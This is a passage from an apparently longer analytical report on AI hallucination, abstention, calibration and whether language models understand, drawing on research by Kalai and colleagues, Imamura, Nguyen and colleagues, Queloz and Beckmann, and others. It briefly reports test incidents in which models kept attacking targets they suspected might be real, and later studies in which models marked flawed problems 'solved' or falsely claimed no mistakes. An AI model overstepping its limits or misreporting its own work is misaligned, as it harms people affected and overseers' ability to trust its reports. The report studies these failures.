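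The people who set up the tests gave the models the false belief, so the models did not hallucinate it. Their mistake was to keep believing it when the evidence turned against it, which is closer to a calibration failure. AA-Omniscience can't detect that failure because it provides no new evidence after the question. Overconfidence is only part of the explanation, because a reckless model can also notice that a target might be real and carry on anyway. Better calibration alone would not prevent that.

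We can't estimate a rate from four incidents without knowing how many similar tests ended harmlessly. But the incidents do show that even a little doubt should have been enough reason to stop. If attacking a real system by mistake does 99 times as much harm as completing the test does good, a model should go ahead only if it is at least 99% sure the target is simulated, so a model that is 95% sure should stop and ask.

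## Why models guess, and whether guessing can be trained away

How long limits on a model's authority should last depends partly on whether developers can train it to stop and ask when it isn't sure enough. A limit that rests on confident error should be permanent if every language model is bound to guess, but it could end once developers improve training and scoring if those are what cause the guessing. Kalai and colleagues argued in *Nature* in April 2026 that they are. They say pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable, and later training could remove them but often doesn't, because the usual tests reward guessing.

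### Why pretraining produces errors

Their proof links writing true statements to a task that sounds easier, which is judging whether a statement is true. Imagine a test made of plausible statements, half of them valid ones from the same source as the training text and half of them errors picked at random. A language model can take this test without extra training, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If the probability is above a cut-off (1 divided by the number of possible errors), the model's verdict is "valid", and otherwise it is "error". Kalai and colleagues prove that

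error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − *δ*,

where *δ* is a measure of miscalibration. If the last two terms are small, a model that misjudges 10% of the statements will write false ones at least about 20% of the time.

A model can misjudge a false statement by giving it a probability above the cut-off. It will then write that statement at least twice as often as the statement appears in the test, because errors make up only half of the test. A model can also misjudge a true statement by giving it a probability below the cut-off. Suppose such statements make up 30% of real text. A calibrated model will then produce statements below the cut-off about 30% of the time. Nearly all of these will be false, because there are few true statements to choose from and each has a tiny probability.

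The correction terms are small for a fact like a birthday. If "I don't know" counts as valid alongside the one right date, the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The other term, *δ*, is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the cut-off and how often real text contains them. Pretraining should keep this gap small, because if it were large, scaling those statements' probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions, and pretraining keeps adjusting the model until no such easy improvements remain.

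The link to judging is useful because researchers already understand why programs misjudge things. Sometimes the program is poorly suited to the task. Language models process text as tokens, which makes it hard for them to count letters. An older kind of model, which predicted each word from only the two words before it, could not tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind". On a pair of sentences that differ only in this way, it had to be wrong at least half the time. A better model can fix errors like these, but it doesn't help when the facts follow no pattern.

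### Facts that appear only once

For facts without a pattern, the proof uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays in fresh text from the same source will be missing from the training text. A calibrated model writes birthdays for the people with missing birthdays about as often as the fresh text does, but picks the right date only about once in 365 times. It should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

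The exact bound is lower because it subtracts 2/364, *δ* and a term for limited data, (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. It holds with 99% probability. With 100 million examples the data term is about 1.5 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model would get at least about 18% wrong. With 1 million examples the term is about 12 points, and the bound drops to about 8%. In the article's supplement, Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above the bound. It memorises every birthday in the training text and picks random dates for the rest.

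Experiments on artificial data agree with the theory. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found that the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly, from about 0%, as the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data grew. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, made the model less well calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucination rate, as expected if calibration keeps the rate up. Researchers still use the framework, which lets them estimate a calibrated model's hallucination rate from simple statistics of its training data (*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, 2026).

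The bound gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, and models rarely get those wrong. It also fails to explain some of the best-known hallucinations. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the argument, Kalai and Vempala (2023) mention lawyers who paid a $5,000 fine for submitting invented court cases. They point out that references to publications usually appear in many places, because authors want people to find their work, so there is no statistical need for a model to invent them. The more likely cause is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. These errors may therefore be easier to remove than wrong birthdays.

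### What the bound leaves open

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask about the same things the training text covers. They expect real pretrained models to err more, because real conditions are worse. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem, because their proof already allows for such examples.

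The assumption that matters most for authority is calibration, which in this proof means that a model produces statements about as often as real text contains them. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would never hallucinate, but it would predict obituaries badly, because they nearly always give the date. The bound therefore applies to models that have only been pretrained, whereas patients and judges use models that developers have trained further to make them helpful and truthful.

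A doctor needs a different kind of calibration, in which a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Developers could train a model to decline questions about strangers' birthdays, and it could still be right 80% of the time when it reported 80% confidence, even though its output would no longer match real text. The theorem therefore doesn't force them to choose between fewer hallucinations and trustworthy confidence. In practice, though, later training has often made confidence less trustworthy too. Kalai and Vempala reproduce a chart in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but much less closely after later training.

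### Why guessing survives later training

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average than saying "I don't know" whenever the model has any chance of being right. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, for example, earns 0.1 points on average. Developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and models, so they end up selecting models that guess.

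Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine score this way. On SWE-bench, a test of software repair, a broken repair and an admission of uncertainty both earn nothing. In the exception, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help solve the problem, which probably includes "I don't know", and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations. A made-up answer may therefore score higher than an admission of uncertainty on this test too.

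To see whether scoring affects which models look best, the researchers tested four leading models of the time on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, with a simple check against hallucination. Each model answered each question twice and compared its two answers. If they were consistent, the first one stood. If not, the model abstained. The table gives the results when the models were not told how their answers would be scored. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores.

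| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 0.43, 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 0.05, 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 0.02, 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 0.07, 0.14 |

For every 100 questions, the check prevented 19 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro and lost 10 right ones, which cut its accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61. For GPT-5, it prevented 30 wrong answers and lost 7 right ones. For all four models, the check is worth having if a wrong answer does a little more than half as much harm as a right one does good. A developer who looked only at Gemini's accuracy would reject it.

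The researchers then stated the scoring in each question, for example by telling the model that abstaining would earn 75% of the credit for a right answer. With the scoring stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. When there was no penalty, the check selected the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, which raised Gemini's accuracy to 0.73. Stating the penalty helped even without the check, raising Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 at a penalty of 1.

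The models abstained more as the penalty rose, unlike those that Wang and colleagues tested, but they still guessed far too often. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that replied "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have beaten them. The instructions stated the exact penalty for an error, so unclear stakes can't explain the guessing, and the most likely explanation is overconfidence.

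This experiment shows that a method for reducing hallucination can look good or bad depending on the scoring rule. It doesn't establish the larger claim that new scoring rules would lead developers to build models that guess less. Claude Fable 5.2 is weak evidence against that claim. It leads on Artificial Analysis's net score, which already penalises wrong answers, yet it still guesses more often than not when it lacks the right answer. The evidence is weak because the net score's penalty is small and most other tests have none.

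Users may also reward guessing. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, cites experiments in which many people preferred a confident falsehood to an admission of ignorance. If developers train models on what users like, better tests might not be enough to stop the guessing. Hospitals and courts can ask for models that admit ignorance, because they buy systems for particular jobs and can write the penalty for an error into the contract.

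### What "inevitable" means

Kalai and Vempala warn against reading *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* as proof that no training could ever solve the problem, though the title suggests it. They give the example of a sentence about what a named person ate for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but a model that writes such sentences from scratch will nearly always make them up. Their theorem covers models that faithfully imitate this kind of text, and developers can train models to do more than imitate.

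Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a much broader claim, about every possible language model. They number all models of the kind people build, and all possible questions. They then define the right answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the right answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's, and so on, so every model gets at least one question wrong. If the right answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all models up to that number, then model 5, for example, is wrong on question 5 and on the infinitely many questions after it. More data, larger models or better prompts would not help, because the proof works for any program.

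However, this proof uses right answers constructed for its own purposes, and nobody has shown that the facts of medicine or law are like that. It also counts any failure to match the right answer as a hallucination, even not finishing an enormous calculation. Xu and colleagues concede that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering, and that their theorem doesn't apply to a model that can consult outside knowledge.

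They still conclude that without aids such as databases, safeguards and human control, language models should not make safety-critical decisions automatically. Their theorem can't support this by itself, because it applies to every computer program and would equally rule out the software in an implanted defibrillator. Any program will fail at some task that a mathematician can define, but a patient's safety depends on whether it fails at the task it has. They also argue that such decisions need empathy and ethical judgment, but the proof doesn't strengthen that separate argument.

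Even an infinite number of errors may not matter in practice. Suppose a model answers every question correctly unless the question is more than a billion letters long. It fails on infinitely many questions, but nobody will ever ask one of them. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that with enough good training data and a suitable method, the probability of a hallucination can be made as close to zero as one likes, even where the result of Xu and colleagues also holds. However, the proof assumes no pattern in the facts that a model could learn from, so "enough" data may be far more than anyone will ever have. The proof shows that a model can make infinitely many errors and still have a low error rate, but not that real models can reach such a rate.

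Imamura asks what happens when a system may abstain. Abstaining on everything avoids all error, so what matters is how many questions a system can answer without ever being wrong. A formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic proves some statements, refutes others and leaves the rest open. No program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every statement the theory proves and "no" to every statement it refutes, even if it may abstain on the open ones. If one could, its "yes" answers would give a computable way to separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, and logicians proved decades ago that no such way exists.

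So a program that is never wrong in this domain must abstain on some questions that have an answer. For simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, a program can answer every settled question correctly. Imamura stresses that the result concerns the worst case and can't be used to estimate how often real models hallucinate.

None of these theorems sets a minimum error rate for a model that may decline to answer. A pharmacy program that stores a correct list of maximum doses, and replies "I don't know" about every drug that isn't on the list, never hallucinates, but it can't do anything else. OpenAI writes in its summary of the research that accuracy will never reach 100%, because nobody can find the answers to some questions, but that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain.

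The mathematics therefore supports a permanent requirement that a model be free to decline cases, with someone ready to take the ones it declines. Forcing a model to decide every case, such as every benefit claim, makes errors certain, while allowing it to decline does not. The mathematics does not support a permanent limit on what models may decide.

### Signals of not knowing

A model can decline the right questions only if some internal signal separates those it can answer from those it can't. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such signals in ten openly available models. Half of their questions had no good answer. Some of these were questions nobody can settle, some came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, and some needed a document that the researchers had removed.

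Just before a model wrote its first token, the researchers subtracted the highest score it gave to any token that begins a reply such as "Don't know" from the highest score it gave to any other token. A positive result predicted that the model would answer. The sign matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, this number was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time. But it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the models would have answered them. That share ranged from 11% for one of the Qwen models to 41% for the smallest Gemma model.

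To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues adjusted the strength of each part of the network to see which parts affected the decision to answer or abstain. In a typical model, only about 5% did. The parts that push towards answering tend to act early, while those that push towards abstaining tend to act late and are often too weak to reverse the decision. When the researchers strengthened the abstaining parts up to threefold, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable questions that they refused rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even strengthening these parts a thousandfold never eliminated answers to unanswerable questions.

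A small program that used the signals from all these parts chose correctly between answering and abstaining in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the models, and cut needless refusals from 32.0% to 12.7%. It also chose better than the models on two sets of questions it had not been trained on. But the gain came mostly from answering more. If half of the questions were unanswerable, these averages imply that the program still answered about 25% of the unanswerable ones, only slightly fewer than the models did, which is a modest improvement for someone worried about confident error.

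The study supports the idea that some guessing comes from a failure to use information the model already has, which better training might correct. It leaves out the more dangerous case of a wrong answer to a question that has a right one, such as the dose of a common drug. A model that has learned the wrong dose may contain no sign of the error. The main tests also used fairly small models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, although the method worked on two larger ones too.

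### What the remedies cost

Looking facts up is the most direct remedy for errors about facts that appear only once in the training text. Kalai and Vempala point out that consulting a database while writing could help even if the database contains only that text, because a database keeps facts such as birthdays separate. They also see no statistical reason for a model to misreport a document it has been given, since a checker can compare the output with the document and discard whatever doesn't match.

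Problems arise when the search finds the wrong thing, as it sometimes did when Hobor and colleagues let models look up population statistics. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested three older OpenAI models on 50 questions with different kinds of source text. When the text was on the right topic but lacked the answer, GPT-4o-mini answered 3 questions out of 10 anyway. When two sources contradicted each other, it chose one source's answer in all 10 cases. An instruction to abstain if the evidence was insufficient brought both figures to zero, but the model also refused one of the 10 questions that the text did answer. With so few questions, the true share of answerable questions it would refuse could be under 1% or over 40%.

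How well such instructions work depends on the model. In another test, Hintsanen gave the models 100 questions with no source text and told them to abstain. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained every time, but the older GPT-3.5-turbo answered 38.

Developers can also train a model to abstain more readily without being told. Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, a model that often abstains, on SimpleQA. Under ordinary instructions it got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. When the researchers told it that errors carried no penalty, it answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. So for every 100 questions, its usual abstentions lost about 6 right answers and prevented about 56 wrong ones. Of the questions it would normally have declined, it would have got only about one in ten right.

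That is an excellent trade for almost any use in which errors matter, yet an accuracy ranking would place GPT-5-mini below o4-mini, which hardly ever abstains. GPT-5-mini shows that a developer can sell a model that declines most of the questions it would get wrong. Getting models to do this on all kinds of questions is harder. Nguyen and colleagues cite large evaluations in which even leading models failed to abstain reliably on questions with false premises or missing context. In those evaluations, neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably fixed the problem.

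Another approach is to block doubtful answers before anyone sees them, without changing the model. The two-answer check in the SimpleQA experiment does this, but it also blocked between 3 and 13 right answers per 100 questions. Hintsanen built a stricter filter that asks the question three times, asks it again in different words, and measures how much of the answer appears in the source text. It averages the three results and blocks the answer if the average is too low. Used alone, this filter reduced wrongful answers from 30–50% to 18–24%, and it blocked none of the answerable questions.

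The filter did badly when sources disagreed. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still picked a side in 70% of those cases, and the filter missed these answers because the models chose the same side each time, in similar words, and the answer appeared in one of the sources. Like the repeated questioning that Schneier and Sanders suggest, the filter can't catch an error the model repeats. Combining the filter with the instruction to abstain reduced wrongful answers to between 0% and 4%, though most of that gain came from the instruction. Two of the three models still refused one answerable question in ten.

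Without source text, the filter blocked 98 to 100 of the 100 questions for every model. Hintsanen counted each block as a success, since the test treated any answer without evidence as a hallucination. But the questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with known answers, and the models could have answered some correctly from memory. A hospital that installed such a filter would see very few hallucinations and might not notice how much good advice the filter also blocked.

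Regulators who lift a limit once a model's error rate falls below some level should therefore also cap the share of cases it declines. Otherwise a developer could pass by making the model refuse nearly everything difficult. Someone still has to deal with the cases it refuses, and a clinic that has cut its staff because the model handles most patients may have nobody left to see the rest.

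## Whether models understand, and what that predicts

Nobody can test a model on every patient or defendant it will be used on, so anyone who gives it authority has to assume that its success on tested cases will carry over to new ones. We usually make that assumption about people because we think they understand the subject. Examiners infer that a medical student who passes a 50-question exam on diabetes could answer many other questions about it. Whether this inference works for a language model depends on whether current models understand, and on whether understanding predicts as much in a model as in a person.

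### Tests of understanding

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) surveys philosophical accounts of understanding that suggest tests researchers can run. Someone who understands a disease should be able to explain how it produces its symptoms and apply that knowledge to unfamiliar patients, including those who don't match the textbook. They should also be able to reason about interventions, such as predicting what would happen if a patient stopped taking a drug. Their beliefs should be connected, so that a diagnosis fits what they say about the disease's course and treatment.

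These tests concern what Lin calls functional understanding, and passing them wouldn't show that a model has experiences or cares about anything. A person who has one of the four abilities usually has the others, so an examiner can test one and assume the rest.

### Correct definitions, wrong uses

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, consistent ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haiku wrongly, so a correct definition is good evidence that a person can recognise and write them. But a model might misunderstand haiku in ways no person would, and then a correct definition would prove little. The researchers call this false appearance of understanding "Potemkin understanding", after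 the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after a correct definition, they misclassified about 28% of examples and failed about 40% of the tasks that asked them to write or edit one. Their paper gives 55% for classification because it doubles the error rate, so that 100% means guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem rhyme. It then paired "out" with "soft", and when the researchers asked whether those words rhyme, it said they don't.

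The researchers did not give the same tasks to people, but judged from examples that a person who understood the concepts would not fail in these ways. That is convincing for "out" and "soft", but less so for deciding whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias. Some models that reason at length before answering were also much more consistent. When the researchers asked models to judge examples they had written themselves, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and OpenAI's o3-mini about 1.5%. But on a broader test in which it wrote, answered and graded its own exam-style questions, o3-mini got about a third of the grades wrong.

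Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, repeated the idea on newer models with visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The researchers added five other uses of the same rule:

- writing a program that carries it out
- telling valid pairs from invalid ones
- making a new valid pair
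- repairing a faulty pair
- working backwards from the second grid to the first

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84–89% of 400 well-known puzzles in the standard way, and two other models solved 63% and 73%. But the five models passed all five additional tests on only 21–58% of the puzzles. The models passed all five tests on 1–8% of 50 puzzles that the researchers wrote themselves.

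Part of this drop comes from giving each model five chances to fail. A model that passed each test 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time if its failures were unrelated. The models also ran mostly at low reasoning effort, and again no people took the five-part test for comparison.

Beger and colleagues report that models often contradict a rule they have stated correctly. When a model's program was right but one of its other answers was wrong, the program and the answer agreed only 21% of the time. Low agreement is expected here, since a wrong answer can hardly agree with a correct program, but the result does make it unlikely that the models had simply learned a slightly different rule and were applying it consistently.

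### What the user believes

A model with connected beliefs about another person would keep what that person thinks separate from what is true. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues tested 24 models on this with 13,000 questions. Zou gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks it what fraction they believe humans use. The right answer is 10%, but ChatGPT explains that the idea is a myth.

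Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and the models released after it were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that...", the models' accuracy was only 1.6% lower for false beliefs than for true ones.

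The contrast suggests that these models can represent a false belief, but when the belief is the user's, they tend to correct it instead of reporting it. If so, the fault may lie more in how developers trained them to treat users than in a missing concept of belief. This fault would matter most in a chatbot that treats patients with delusions. A court more often needs to know what a third person believed, such as whether a defendant thought the victim had a gun, and the newer models rarely failed on such questions.

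Later models handle more complicated beliefs. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that leading models made no errors when asked what one character thinks another falsely believes. This task differs from Suzgun's, so the result doesn't show that models have stopped correcting users who ask about their own beliefs.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained why orbits have that shape, and people could also use it to solve problems unrelated to planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

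Researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions until its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force between a planet and its sun, and searched for the formula that best matched its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search instead found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. The same search found Newton's law every time when applied to a simple program that was given the masses, positions and velocities directly.

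This network was not trained on text, so the experiment shows that a model can predict almost perfectly without the underlying law, but not that chatbots lack the law. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and asked for the remaining forces. Most of the predictions were poor. But the instructions called the forces "outcomes", so the models had to infer which law was relevant, which is harder than applying a law to a problem one recognises.

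### Problems with no solution

A model that grasps the physics should also notice when a problem is physically impossible. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid version and one they had made impossible by changing a single detail. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads must lift the left end by about 3.5 mm, but in the flawed version a gauge shows that end moving down. The researchers did not warn the models that any problem might be flawed, and each reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve".

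Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems. Some older models did very badly. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected only three. In 14 cases it ran a check that should have revealed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from the result.

Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. The models pointed out the flaw in all 12 replies, but in 11 of them they then solved a corrected version of the problem and still marked the original as "solved". An engineer who read the whole reply would learn about the flaw, but software that read only the status would treat the original problem as solved.

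Those models failed in how they used the knowledge, and part of that failure was in how they reported it. Yang and Wang retested four models, replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking them to name the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

### Structure inside the models

Researchers can't tell from behaviour alone how a model reached its answer, so some look inside the model. They identify features, which are patterns of activity that stand for particular things, and trace which features activate which others. Queloz and Beckmann describe how Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Lindsey's team told the model about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes, and asked which other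 symptom to check for. The model answered "visual disturbances".

A doctor would ask the same question, because the case suggests pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect sight. In Haiku, the patient's symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, which then activated features for its remaining symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model asked about decreased appetite instead, which fits a rival diagnosis of gallbladder or bile duct disease. The model's question therefore depended partly on the diagnosis, and not only on which phrases often appear together.

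That experiment concerned one answer to one question, but other researchers have found a more general mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about dates. When asked which month comes eight months after June, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. If the model had only memorised pairs of months, this mechanism would serve no purpose.

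These findings count against the view that models only stitch words together. But researchers can't yet trace everything that happens inside the largest models, and most of the detailed evidence comes from smaller ones. Queloz and Beckmann argue, plausibly, that larger models should be able to learn whatever smaller ones can, but a hospital can't tell from this whether its own model uses a sound mechanism for a particular patient.

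### Proofs and unchecked work

The strongest behavioural evidence comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the problem's size. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), notes that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

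In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026), Lean has checked the main result. The model could not have copied these results from its training text, because nobody had found them before.

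A checker like Lean lets a system discard its failed proofs. Suppose that each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of being right. After 500 attempts, the system has a better than 99% chance of having at least one correct proof, even though about 99 in every 100 attempts were wrong. A published proof is therefore weak evidence of how far to trust the system's next unchecked answer.

The proofs are good evidence that these systems can apply and connect mathematical ideas in new cases, which is much of what the tests of understanding require. There are so many possible proofs that blind guessing would never come close to a 1% success rate, so a system must have some grasp of which ideas might work. Human mathematicians also throw away most of their attempts.

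No checker can pick the right diagnosis out of 500 attempts. In most consequential decisions, the system or a person has to judge the work before the outcome is known, and models are often poor judges of their own work. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) had leading models solve problems in imaginary worlds with different laws of physics, such as one in which force equals mass times velocity. In 22 of the 30 trials in which a model made at least one mistake, it then claimed to have made none. The counts are small, but they are consistent with the bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in models' confidence in their own answers.

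The research group Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it gave six recent models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking them to check their output would probably not have helped much.

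Epoch's result shows how little a standard score can predict. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The result doesn't show that the models failed to understand the material, since a bright new employee might also choose the wrong findings to emphasise.

### Many mechanisms, one answer

To explain how a language model can be brilliant at one task and poor at the next, Queloz and Beckmann compare it to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes on a table for their successors. Some jurors are experts and others judge witnesses by their manner. Nobody presides, but the jury still has to return one verdict. Likewise, many mechanisms inside a model contribute to each token, and a crude one can outweigh a more reliable one.

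A good result may come from a bad mechanism. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 to reliably tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, but it relied partly on the actors' names, and swapping one name for another often reversed its classification. A model may also explain its answer with a valid method that it did not use. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating that the total is near 92 and separately working out that it ends in 5. When asked how it got 95, it describes carrying the one, the method taught in school.

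Failure is just as hard to interpret. Vafa and others trained a network on the turns taken by Manhattan taxis. It went wrong when they forced it to take detours, and they concluded that it was far from having learned the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from inside the network. The network got lost because it represented its own position on the map too weakly when the route was unlike those in its training. On this view, when GPT-4o failed to rhyme, it knew the rhyme scheme and could tell which words rhyme, but that knowledge didn't control what it wrote.

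Queloz and Beckmann distinguish how deeply a model understands something from how reliably that understanding controls its output. A model with shallow understanding that always controls its output can have the same uneven record as one with deep understanding that often doesn't. The distinction is useful to a developer, who may be able to train the second model to use the understanding it already has, but a user gains nothing from that understanding when the model fails to use it.

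The puzzle results from Beger and colleagues suggest that success on one task is weaker evidence about the next than an examiner would assume, but far from worthless. On the well-known puzzles, models passed all five tests 7 to 19 percentage points more often than they would have if success on one test were unrelated to success on the others. The researchers also took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test. Testing five different uses of a rule once each exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while testing one use five times did so in 20.2%, so repeating the same kind of question would have exposed most of the failures.

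The engineering results are similar. Across the 14 models, those that solved more of the valid problems tended to reject more of the impossible ones (rank correlation 0.70). But Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 valid problems and rejected 7 of 30 impossible ones, while GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28. A buyer who compared these two models only on the valid problems would have chosen the one that rejected far fewer impossible ones.

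People can also do well at one task and badly at a related one. Queloz and Beckmann cite research in which people who were confident that they understood a familiar mechanism found out how fragmentary their understanding was when they tried to explain it. None of these studies compared people and models on the same set of related tasks, so the size of the difference between them remains a guess.

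### Whether the word adds anything

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to trust a model's unusual diagnosis. The model scored 95% on a test of diagnosis, but she can't tell from that score whether this case is like the 5% it got wrong. She could check its record on similar patients, but which patients count as similar depends on what is causing the illness, which is what she wants to find out. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that she has to ask how the model reached its answer, and whether it responded to the causes of disease or to superficial cues. They argue that this amounts to asking whether the model understood, even if she doesn't use that word. Someone who calls models mere pattern-matchers still relies on the idea of understanding when they distinguish pattern-matching that deserves trust from pattern-matching that doesn't.

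Queloz and Beckmann are right that an average score isn't enough, but some ways of sorting good answers from bad don't depend on how the model reached them. The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues used, for example, tests only whether a model gives the same answer twice. Queloz and Beckmann could reply that giving stable answers is a sign of understanding. But if "understanding" covers every sign of reliability, using the word doesn't change what the doctor should do.

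Instead of asking whether models understand, Lin would ask which tasks a system can reliably perform and what kind of agency people are unknowingly attributing to it. Evaluators should test the whole product, including its instructions and search tools, because these can change the results substantially. On one test, adding retrieval made GPT-4's answers 33–49% more accurate. Lin also criticises publishers' policies for stating that models "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". An editor can't check a manuscript against that sentence, or tell from it when it has gone out of date.

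Describing a model's competence by task is difficult because someone has to decide where one task ends and another begins. Competence can be uneven even within triage, as it was with OpenAI's health tool. To find such gaps before patients encounter them, evaluators need ideas about what a model might have learned in place of the real subject. They can get these ideas from tests of understanding, which include asking a model to use a rule it has just stated, changing one fact that should change the answer, and making the problem impossible to check whether the model's answer points this out.

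Some evidence suggests that tests of this sort detect differences that ordinary scores miss. In the puzzle study, MiniMax M2.5 beat Kimi K2.5 by 73% to 63% on the standard task, but Kimi passed all five additional tests almost twice as often (39% against 21%). Vafa and colleagues came closer to showing that such a test can predict performance on new cases. They trained five types of network on the board game Othello and measured how much each one's guesses in new situations depended on the actual position of the pieces. The networks that did better on this measure also learned new tasks better, such as judging which player had more pieces. This is the kind of link that would make understanding worth measuring, although results from five small networks and a board game are weak evidence about medicine.

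The idea of understanding is most useful for deciding what to test. Once evaluators know how a model performs on a wide range of such tests, saying that it does or doesn't understand won't help them predict the next case any better. A regulator can require the tests without mentioning understanding in the rule.

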